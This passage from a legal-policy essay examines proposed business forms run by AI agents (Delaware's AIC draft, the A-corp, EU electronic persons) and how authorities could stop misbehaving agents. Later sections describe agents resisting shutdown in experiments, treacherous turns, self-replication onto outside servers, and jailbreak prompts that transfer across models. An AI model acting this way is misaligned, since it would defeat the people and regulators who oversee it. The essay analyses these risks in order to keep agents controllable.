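Suppose the agent sends $120,000 instead. A member who knew that the payment broke the rule must return the excess, about $70,000, but one who left the payments to the agent and never checked could deny knowing. The claimant would then have to rely on the duty to contribute, or on the general law of voidable transfers, which the draft appears to leave in place.

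The rules on winding up are more favourable to the member than the German rule on shareholders' loans. If the AIC owes the member an unpaid distribution, that debt ranks behind the claims of general unsecured creditors, but a loan from the member keeps its ordinary priority. The AIC must also cover most of the costs that the member incurs in lawsuits over the member's role, so if a claimant sues both, the AIC may spend money on the member's lawyers that could have paid the claim.

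The AIC is only partly protected from its member's creditors. A creditor with a judgment against the member can collect the member's distributions and, if those are too slow, ask a court to sell the member's whole interest in the AIC. The creditor can't take the AIC's assets directly. But a member that goes bankrupt stops being the member, and the AIC then dissolves because it has none. The AIC's creditors still get paid first, but a healthy business may have to close because of its member's debts. In Hansmann and Kraakman's terms, this resembles the weak entity shielding of a partnership, unless federal bankruptcy law overrides the clause that removes a bankrupt member.

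A dissolved AIC can write to its known creditors and give them at least 120 days to claim. For everyone else, it can publish one notice in a newspaper that circulates in Delaware, after which they have three years to sue. Someone in Lisbon whose files the agent damaged would be unlikely to see that notice. The three years could also end after the statute does, since it expires 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extends it. Existing debts would presumably survive the expiry, but the draft has no provision for them.

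### What suppliers and strangers can find out

Before dealing with a counterparty, an AIC must disclose who its member is, its registration number and when the test should end. It must also explain how to complain, that Delaware doesn't endorse it, and that disputes will go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury. For a payment of a tenth of a cent, software on both sides would have to exchange and store these disclosures automatically.

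The public filings would solve several problems claimants had with DAOs. They name the member and a registered agent, who must have a staffed office in Delaware and already serve more than 50 other companies. The registered agent receives instructions for notifying the AI. The AI must record every action it takes, and the member must keep the records, including the AI's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after the test.

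The filings don't include wallet addresses, however, so a supplier who knows only an address can't look up the owner. Quinn also notes that many of the records companies submit to regulators are exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. A claimant could seek the company's own copies through discovery, but someone checking an AIC before dealing with it would see much less.

A stranger who never deals with the company gets no disclosure. But the required notice describes the liability shield as applying "solely in connection with a transaction involving the innovation", so a stranger could argue that the shield doesn't apply without a transaction. The member would answer that the liability section covers every debt of the AIC. The stranger's reading is fairer, because a supplier can decline to deal with the company after reading the warning, while a stranger has no such choice. Legislators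 who agree should put the limit in the liability section itself.

### The politics of the draft

The project began with the state legislature's House Joint Resolution 7. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) then formed a subcommittee to design a sandbox for AI agents in corporate governance. According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the bill as of 19 November 2026. Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. The bill will need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax of $1,000 a year for each AIC.

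Delaware has a financial interest in the outcome, which is the kind of incentive that worried LoPucki. Company taxes and fees bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, the Secretary of State, told the commission that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit".

On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer requesting documents about safety assessments and the industry's part in the plan. According to TechSpot, Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do about AI. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter. The inquiry into industry's part could start with Norm Ai, the firm Nay runs, which Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say leads the partnership developing the framework for companies' involvement.

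Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI-run businesses will move offshore or onto anonymous systems that no court can reach if the United States gives them no lawful way to operate. The AIC seems unlikely to attract the deployers they have in mind. Those who want to stay anonymous won't apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General, and those willing to give a name can already let an agent run an ordinary LLC, without the minimum capital or the disclosures. The most likely applicants are firms that want an exemption from some licensing rule, or more certainty about veil piercing. The sandbox could still produce useful evidence about how agents run companies, though mostly from careful deployers.

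### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues begin with the difficulty of identifying which AI did something. They imagine that in 2030 an app offers to speed up a home's internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap models no longer exist, and nobody claims the version of the app recorded in the log.

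The A-corp, a proposed company that humans own and AIs run, would give a group of AIs a single legal identity. Its owners must be identifiable. They give the company's digital certificate to a top-level AI manager, which can grant other AIs limited permissions. Any act that carries the certificate is legally the A-corp's own, and a claimant can trace it to the owners.

The $8,000 computing order discussed earlier shows the advantage. If the manager had given the purchasing agent permission to spend only $500, the order would exceed that permission and would not bind the A-corp. If sellers could check the permission before they delivered, they would know whether the order was binding, and no court would have to decide what authority the agent had appeared to have.

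The certificate is less suited to torts. Ignoring acts done without a certificate makes sense for contracts, but an agent can delete a stranger's files without presenting one. In tort cases, courts should also accept ordinary evidence, such as logs showing that the program ran on computers the A-corp paid for. An intruder could also obtain the certificate, much as one gained access to aixbt's dashboard. The A-corp would then seem to owe whatever the intruder signed for, unless the law made an exception for theft.

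Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption won't be enough, so they propose legal requirements at points that agents can't easily avoid, such as access to computing power and American markets. For example, a cloud company might have to refuse any agent without a certificate. This is an advantage over Delaware's scheme, which applies only to volunteers. However, a program on its deployer's own hardware could still escape a rule aimed at cloud companies.

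Under the A-corp proposal, human owners would be liable for harm they could reasonably have averted, and the A-corp's own assets would cover the rest. Its proponents compare an AI to a shop employee who commits a murder. The employer may have had no way of knowing the employee's intentions, and could not watch every employee all day. A careful owner likewise may not know an AI's real goals or be able to predict its decisions, and checking every decision would cost more than the agent is worth. The proponents also expect that putting the A-corp's assets at risk would influence the AIs that run it, an argument discussed further in connection with stopping misbehaving agents.

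The paper's reasons for limiting owners' liability show why it may be unfair to blame an owner, but they are weaker as reasons to leave a victim unpaid. An owner who can't predict an agent has still chosen to run it and will keep the profits. Strict liability doesn't require the owner to predict anything, since the owner can buy insurance or use a less dangerous agent. A better argument for the limit, which the paper also makes available, is that people who use AIs will prefer to be hard to trace if being traced makes them liable. Unlimited liability would therefore give owners a strong reason not to register. Compulsory insurance would reduce that problem without limiting the victim's compensation to the A-corp's assets.

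### Electronic persons and the liability shield

In a February 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to examine several options, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register. Another option was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for making good any damage they caused.

*Of, For, and By the People* (Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, 2017) sets out the main objection to giving robots legal personality, which is that people would use it to shield themselves from liability. A manufacturer could blame the robot, leaving the victim with a claim against a machine that has no money and that punishment would not deter. The paper accepts that a legislature could give robots legal personality, as it has companies, but argues that the disadvantages for people harmed by robots outweigh the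 benefits.

The collapse of the International Tin Council shows what can happen when creditors can sue only the artificial person. Governments set up the council to stabilise the price of tin, and it ran out of money in October 1985 with debts of hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors sued the member states in England. In 1989 the House of Lords ruled that the council was a separate legal person and that the states did not owe its debts. The states paid part of the money in a settlement, but only after years of litigation.

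The objection is strongest if the new legal person has no assets and the people behind it are not liable. A victim could recover more from a robot with $2 million of insurance than from a bankrupt owner. The European Parliament's list included insurance, but it also suggested limited liability for manufacturers and owners who paid into the compensation fund, so what a victim could recover would have depended on the size of the fund. In October 2020 the Parliament passed another resolution, on civil liability for AI, which said it was not necessary to give AI systems legal personality.

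Critics can make the same objection to an ordinary LLC, which has long protected people who run risky businesses with little capital. A more useful question is therefore whether a new form protects the owner more than an LLC does. The AIC does in one respect, because it rules out some veil-piercing arguments when the company has enough capital. But it also requires minimum capital and makes the member contribute more. Whether it leaves victims worse off than an LLC would depends largely on how courts interpret the duty to contribute and how much money the member has.

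### States that refuse to recognise AI as a person

Utah, Idaho and North Dakota, by contrast, have excluded AI from legal personhood. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. If the bill became law, a human would have to replace the agent Manfred in any management post it held at Aineko, the Ohio company it is said to have formed.

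Like an LLC run by software, an AIC could probably still trade in most of these states, because the legal person is the company, not its software. This argument is a little harder to make under the Delaware draft, because its definition of a "person" includes the AI agent when it acts as manager. The draft also calls the manager an agent of the company and binds it to the operating agreement, but gives the AI no right to enforce that agreement. Opponents could present this as a limited grant of personhood. The draft could avoid the dispute by using "manager" throughout and keeping "person" for humans and organisations.

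A ban on AI personhood keeps a deployer from arguing that the software owns the wallet or owes the debts. It doesn't add money to the wallet or help identify the deployer. California's statute on autonomous AI prevents much the same evasion without mentioning personhood, and it applies to deployers whether or not their agent has an LLC.

The table compares the proposed forms with an ordinary LLC that lets an agent run its business.

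| Form | Who owns it | Who pays if its own money runs out | What capital it needs | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLC | Its members, usually people or companies | Normally nobody, apart from guarantors, wrongdoers and owners a court reaches by veil piercing | Usually no fixed minimum | Anyone who files the forms |
| Delaware AIC | One member, which in the sandbox must be a Delaware entity | The member, through its disputed duty to contribute or one of the exceptions | The five tests, with a minimum set by the Secretary of State | Applicants the committee approves |
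| A-corp | Identifiable humans | Owners who could reasonably have averted the harm | What its owners supply and it earns | AI-run entities with registered owners, eventually under legal requirements |
| Electronic person | The robot's existing owner, unless the law changed that | An insurer or compensation fund, under the accompanying options | Insurance or a fund, with no amount fixed | The most sophisticated autonomous robots |

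Neither the AIC nor the A-corp covers an agent that nobody owns. Someone with a claim against such an agent would still have to look for its former deployer or a company able to freeze its tokens. Both forms could make these agents rarer if suppliers and hosts began refusing to deal with any agent that couldn't name its owner.

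## Stopping a misbehaving agent: does legal capacity help or hinder?

While an agent is still deleting a stranger's files, stopping it matters more than ranking the claims against it. Legal capacity affects who can order the agent to stop, who has to obey and who can object. A court can seize a registered entity's property, but the entity or the people behind it can also defend its rights in court.

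A court or regulator can try to cut off an agent's money, computing, credentials or legal existence. The table compares an agent with no legal wrapper, an agent that runs a registered entity with partial legal capacity (such as Delaware's proposed AIC), and an agent that is itself a full legal person, which remains hypothetical.

| What the authority cuts off | Agent with no wrapper | Registered entity with partial capacity | Agent with full personhood |
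|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Issuers and exchanges can freeze it, and often nobody objects | A court can name the entity, and its owner can demand a hearing | The agent can demand a hearing itself |
| Computing | The host, or whoever rents the server, can stop it | The host can stop it, but the entity may sue for breach of contract | If the agent owns its servers, there is no host to ask |
| Credentials | Each firm has to withdraw its own | One registry could suspend them all | The agent loses its licences but keeps its legal identity |
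| Legal existence | There is nothing to dissolve | A court or regulator can dissolve the entity | No existing procedure dissolves a person |

Cutting off an agent's money works slowly, because an agent that has paid for a month of server time can keep doing damage until the month ends. Full legal personhood could also make the money harder to freeze. In *Luis v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not freeze money that a defendant needed to pay her lawyer if it was not linked to the alleged crime. An agent facing criminal charges might make the same claim.

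Cutting off an agent's computing stops it at once. An agent needs a server and an AI model, often from different companies, and either company can stop it. The model's supplier can refuse the agent's requests without knowing where the server is. An agent that runs a downloadable model on its own machine doesn't depend on either company. The authority should secure the wallet's keys before anyone switches off a machine.

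Credentials are the passwords, access tokens and certificates that other systems check before they deal with the agent. Without them, the program still runs but can't use a bank account or open a customer's files. Under the A-corp proposal of Arbel and colleagues, a seller could check an AI's permissions against a public registry in milliseconds. The A-corp could revoke one AI's permissions without stopping its others. If a regulator could also suspend the A-corp's master key, every seller that checked the registry would see the suspension at once. A mistake or a break-in at the registry could shut down lawful businesses just as quickly.

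Dissolving a company ends its authority to take on new business, but it doesn't switch off any software.

### What registration gives the authorities

Allen and colleagues explain that an unregistered agent is hard to fit into financial regulation. American rules apply mostly to businesses that exchange or administer cryptocurrency for others, and an agent that holds its own key and pays other agents directly may never deal with such a business. Prosecutors have pursued people who put continuing effort into running a service, but if no human directs the agent's payments, it is unclear who the operator is.

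Registration settles that question in advance. The draft bill from the Delaware General Assembly requires each applicant to name an individual as its contact with regulators, and each AIC to give its registered agent the contact details of a human representative. The AIC also has capital that a court can seize.

Section 8005 of the draft requires an applicant to describe the emergency measures it would use to end any unauthorised activity by its agent. The applicant must also swear that it has the "technical and operational ability to terminate" the agent, either at the end of the test or earlier if officials suspend it. An applicant could not truthfully swear this about an agent sealed in hardware that nobody can reach.

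The committee that admits applicants must judge whether their plans for ending a test are sufficient, but the draft doesn't expressly require a demonstration. It would be useful to add a drill in which the applicant stops a running copy of the agent in front of an inspector and shows that the applicant can still reach the money. The inspector should repeat the drill after major updates, because an applicant can lose the ability to stop its agent, for example if the agent gains access to servers the applicant doesn't control.

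Section 8009 allows immediate suspension. The Sandbox Administrator, who is the Secretary of State or someone the Secretary chooses, can end a company's participation and order its AIC dissolved. The Administrator needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the company has done something prohibited or is about to. Prohibited conduct includes crimes, deceptive trade practices, business outside the AIC's stated purpose, and anything "harmful to the interests of this State or its residents".

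The company can appeal to the Sandbox Committee, but the order stays in force unless the Administrator pauses it. The Secretary of State chairs that committee and appoints two of its other nine voting members. The draft allows no further appeal.

This speed is appropriate for software that can spend $300,000 in an afternoon. The lack of court review is harder to defend, and it could lead a court to strike down the power. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court upheld a city's power to seize and destroy rotten poultry without a hearing, partly because the owner could sue afterwards. If Delaware closed a healthy business by mistake, the owner could argue in federal court that the state had denied it due process, and a state statute can't block that claim. Immediate suspension followed by a court hearing within two weeks would stop the agent just as fast.

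A slower remedy is to ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to dissolve the AIC. Creditors, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General can do this if the AIC has too little capital or acts unlawfully or outside its purpose. The court can choose a milder remedy, and it can appoint a receiver to wind up the company.

Neither section 8009 nor the court procedure expressly requires anyone to switch off the agent. A dissolved AIC may keep trading for a reasonable time to get a better price for its assets, and the draft doesn't specify whether the agent may run it during that time. But if the member removes the agent and keeps the company, the member must run the business until it appoints a new agent, which it must do within 30 days. A regulator could therefore have a dangerous program stopped without destroying a company that owes people money.

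### Would an agent with money to lose behave better?

Arbel and colleagues argue that legal capacity can influence an agent before anyone has to stop it. They start from what they call the resource constraint thesis, which holds that an agent needs resources to achieve any goal. These include money, licences and, above all, the computing power it runs on. If the AIs in charge of an A-corp can pursue their goals only with the A-corp's property, a court can deter harmful acts by taking some of that property. This works if the AIs recognise that a poorer A-corp can do less, even if they don't fear punishment or respect the law.

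Suppose an A-corp has $200,000 and could get $50,000 worth of use out of a competitor's stolen customer files. If it estimates a 20 per cent chance of losing all its money, the expected penalty is $40,000 and the theft is still profitable, but at 30 per cent the penalty rises to $60,000 and exceeds the gain. The deterrent therefore depends on detection as much as on capital, and like that of any judgment-proof company, it weakens as the money runs out.

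There is still little evidence for the argument. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models change their choices when the legal penalties change. But a model that responds to a penalty it has just read about may not respond to one it expects to avoid.

Human ownership also weakens the deterrent, because a fine on an A-corp takes money from its owners. The AI loses something only if it would have used the money for its own goals. Arbel and colleagues accept that an owner whose AI has different goals might withdraw the money and close the company. They suggest that an owner with a productive AI might instead pay it a kind of salary, a share of the money to spend as it liked. Without a salary, the threat of a fine works only on an AI that wants the business to succeed.

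They also argue that an agent that copied itself outside its A-corp would struggle to buy computing, because sellers get legal protection when they contract with an A-corp but none when they deal with an anonymous program. This is persuasive for sales on credit, but a seller that takes payment with each request, as under x402, needs much less protection. The A-corp's proponents also acknowledge that some sellers will prefer not to ask who their customers are, which is one reason they want the law to make sellers check.

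An A-corp might also give an agent less reason to resist shutdown, as some AI models have done in experiments. If an agent's goals were tied to its A-corp, replacing one program would not defeat them, because the company would keep its property and contracts. Arbel and colleagues concede that individual programs might still value their own survival, so an authority can't rely on this effect.

### Trade as a reason for peace

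Two of the A-corp's three proponents, Salib and Goldstein, had already argued more broadly for giving AIs economic rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that humans and future AIs that can plan as well as humans can, but have different goals, would face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do better by attacking, whatever the other did, even though both would be better off at peace.

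Suppose peace is worth 50 to each side. If one side attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 60 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 20. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 20. Now suppose that trade would give each side another 50 over the coming years if they stay at peace. Peace is then worth 100, while attacking a peaceful partner still brings 60. Each side now prefers peace if it expects the other to keep it. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

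Salib and Goldstein think this kind of trade requires the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for torts. An AI has little reason to work for payment if the customer can refuse to pay or anyone can take the money back. They expect little benefit from a right against needless harm, like the one the law gives some animals. They favor granting rights for the sake of human safety and don't claim that AIs deserve them.

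The argument concerns AIs powerful enough to threaten humanity, so it hardly applies to a shopping agent with $400 in its wallet. It would also be weaker if AIs came to need almost nothing that humans could sell them. And it conflicts with letting officials shut agents down whenever they choose, because an AI that expects to lose everything that way has less reason to value future trade. Legislators could reduce the conflict by treating the program and the company's money separately. An emergency order would stop the program at once, but the company would keep its lawful earnings unless a court found a reason to take them.

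### When legal capacity gets in the way

An agent with no wrapper has no standing (the right to bring a case), so only a deployer or someone else with an interest can contest its shutdown. A company can sue the regulator that closes it, and a company run by an agent could produce objections at any hour for almost nothing. Delaware's draft reduces this problem by letting only the member sue in the AIC's name, but it doesn't expressly stop the agent from directing the defence when somebody sues the AIC.

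Property rights over computing are a greater danger. If an agent-run company owns its servers, no hosting company can switch them off, and officials may have to find the building and get a warrant. A legal identity also makes computing easier to rent. Allen and colleagues cite tests in which models that tried to set up copies of themselves on outside servers struggled particularly with identity checks. A properly registered company might pass those checks, so registration would remove an obstacle for some agents unless hosts also had to confirm that a human could stop the program.

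Bankruptcy could delay a shutdown. When an American company files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay halts most lawsuits against it and most attempts to take control of its property. An outsider seeking an injunction against the company would first have to ask the bankruptcy judge to lift the stay, and a host might need permission to end the server contract. In a reorganisation, the existing managers normally stay in charge, so the agent could keep running an AIC unless the court appointed a trustee because of dishonesty or gross mismanagement.

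Section 362 of the Bankruptcy Code lets governments continue criminal prosecutions and enforce their police and regulatory powers despite the stay, so a state could still enforce an order to stop deleting files. It could not use this exception to collect a money judgment, and the exception may not always cover dissolution. In *Hillis Motors v. Hawaii Automobile Dealers' Association* (1993), a federal appeals court held that Hawaii had violated the stay by dissolving a bankrupt car dealer over missing annual filings. A state would have a much stronger safety argument for closing a dangerous agent.

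An agent with no wrapper can't file for bankruptcy, so it can't cause this delay, although its deployer's bankruptcy could. Delaware could remove much of the risk by letting only the member file for bankruptcy on an AIC's behalf, since federal courts look to state law to decide who may file for a company. The draft's rule on lawsuits might already do this, but a bankruptcy petition may not count as an action to enforce the AIC's rights.

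An agent-run company might also move its registration to a country that imposes fewer duties, much as ordinary companies choose between American states. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments can still control access to their markets and to computing. That would work best against an agent that needs a large data centre or American customers, and less well against one that could operate from many countries because it needs only a small server and sells to anyone.

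Limited liability can also leave an owner with less reason to intervene. The judgment-proof problem makes it profitable to take on work that costs society more than it earns, and an owner could leave a dangerous agent running for the same reason. Delaware's draft partly corrects this by making members liable for business they should have known was outside the AIC's purpose. But that exception doesn't help if the agent does its permitted work dangerously.

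### Deception and the gradual loss of human control

An AI might behave well until it had enough power to achieve harmful goals. AI safety researchers call this a treacherous turn, and an A-corp might help such an AI get rich before it turned. Arbel and colleagues reply that an AI with hidden goals would seek resources anyway, and an A-corp would at least put them where a court could see and confiscate them. They add that an AI with a lawful way to get what it wants would gain less by breaking the law.

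The reply is more convincing for an impatient AI than for a patient one. Officials can see from the records that an A-corp has $50 million, but not what it is saving for. A deceptive AI would look like a successful business until it acted, and confiscation would work only if officials seized the money before the AI moved it. Limiting how much an A-corp may hold until it passes a new review would therefore protect people better than visibility alone.

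Arbel and colleagues also expect other A-corps to help stop a dangerous one, because they profit from a stable legal order. But Allen and colleagues point out that different AI models tend to fail in similar ways, and that a prompt that gets around one model's safeguards can work on others too. If most A-corps ran on a few related models, many might become dangerous at the same time. The A-corp's proponents suggest that governments could require developers to train models in different ways, but regulators would need a way to tell whether the models really differed.

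They also reply that A-corps would have to monitor their subordinate AIs, and that humans could use the same tools on the A-corps. This is plausible if A-corps share the tools, but a deceptive A-corp would know how the tools worked.

Gradual disempowerment is a slower danger, in which humans lose influence as AIs take over more of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that this could happen even without A-corps, with most of the profits going to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, which might discourage work less than taxing people does, because AIs may not value leisure. Voters could also ban AIs from critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only as it builds a record of good conduct.

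Governments can tax AI companies too, so redistribution is a weak reason to create A-corps. The political remedies assume that voters would keep control over very rich companies. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court protected independent political spending by corporations, and an A-corp might claim the same protection. Human owners would still get the profits, but those who leave every decision to their AIs could lose influence long before they lose money.

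### Agents that nobody can halt

All of these legal powers assume that someone can carry out the order. Marino and Juels warn that there may be no practical way to stop a harmful agent that uses cryptocurrency, even after people have identified it. In their example, someone tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, and it launches a pyramid scheme in a smart contract. The contract could go on taking victims' money even if someone switched off the agent.

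They acknowledge that exchanges and companies that hold customers' keys can still refuse service, and that some contracts have an escape hatch. They call for research on spending limits, wallets that need several signatures, and kill switches in the contracts that agents create. Stablecoin issuers could also demand proof of human approval before an unusual payment, though an agent might deceive the person who approves it. Many of these protections must be in place before the agent gets any money, so a court that learns of the agent only after it has done damage can't add them.

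In their survey, Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down. Someone might release one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape its restrictions and copy itself. A conventional platform can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a payment, but nobody has that authority over decentralised infrastructure. Reputation can't replace that authority, because an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm. Allen and colleagues leave open which technical and institutional measures could reliably detect and stop such agents.

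In the tests that Allen and colleagues cite, models could do many of the separate tasks involved in copying themselves to outside servers, but not the whole job. That is weak reassurance about newer models, because the survey reports that the length of tasks that agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), the evaluation group METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

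Qu and colleagues describe stages through which an agent could become harder to stop. At first, a sponsor pays for everything and can end the agent by closing its account. An agent that covers its own costs no longer needs the sponsor's money, but its host can still switch it off. Once it can set up copies with other hosts, it survives if new copies appear faster than people remove them. In the last stage, it also changes its methods when companies block it.

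Authorities should cut off money and computing together, because a group of copies shrinks only when hosts remove copies faster than the group can add them. Suppose a group has $100 a day left after running costs and each new copy costs $20, so it can add five copies a day. If hosts remove four a day, the group grows by one. If issuers also freeze $40 of its daily income, it can add only three, and the group starts to shrink. Qu and colleagues think central control can make such agents rarer but can't rule them out, since copies can run in several countries and the people who release them may be anonymous.

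### Which powers to grant and which to withhold

Qu and colleagues propose attaching duties to an agent's funds while keeping its backers liable. Their proposal could include a limited legal personality for the agent, made up mostly of duties. A claimant could then sue the agent, and a court could fine it, order it to stop, or make it carry insurance or post a bond. The case for holding the backers liable would be strongest if they had left out required safeguards.

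A legislature could combine that approach with the useful parts of the Delaware draft and the A-corp. The table applies to an entity run by an agent and owned by an identifiable human or company.

| Power | Who should have it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hold money | The entity | It registers its wallet addresses, and a custodian holds the required capital where the agent can't spend it |
| Make contracts | The entity | Sellers can check the agent's limits |
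| Be sued and fined | The entity | Its backers remain liable for their own conduct |
| Sue to collect debts | The entity | A named human authorises the case |
| Contest a shutdown | The owner | The agent stays off until a court decides |
| File for bankruptcy | The owner | An independent trustee replaces the agent as manager |
| Own the servers the agent runs on | Nobody connected with the agent | An independent host can stop the program and preserve its records |
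| Move the registration abroad or form other companies | The owner | A regulator approves first |

The rule on servers would be the most expensive. It would also bar hobbyists from running agents on home computers, so legislators should apply it only above a set level of risk, such as permission to alter other people's files or control of more than $100,000. Below that level, a tested off switch and a named owner would probably be enough.

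Salib and Goldstein might object that an AI gains little from money its owner controls. A legislature that accepted their argument could let the owner set aside part of the entity's earnings for lawful purposes the AI chose. The AI could lose that money through misconduct, but would have no right to spend it on servers or lawyers to keep itself running.
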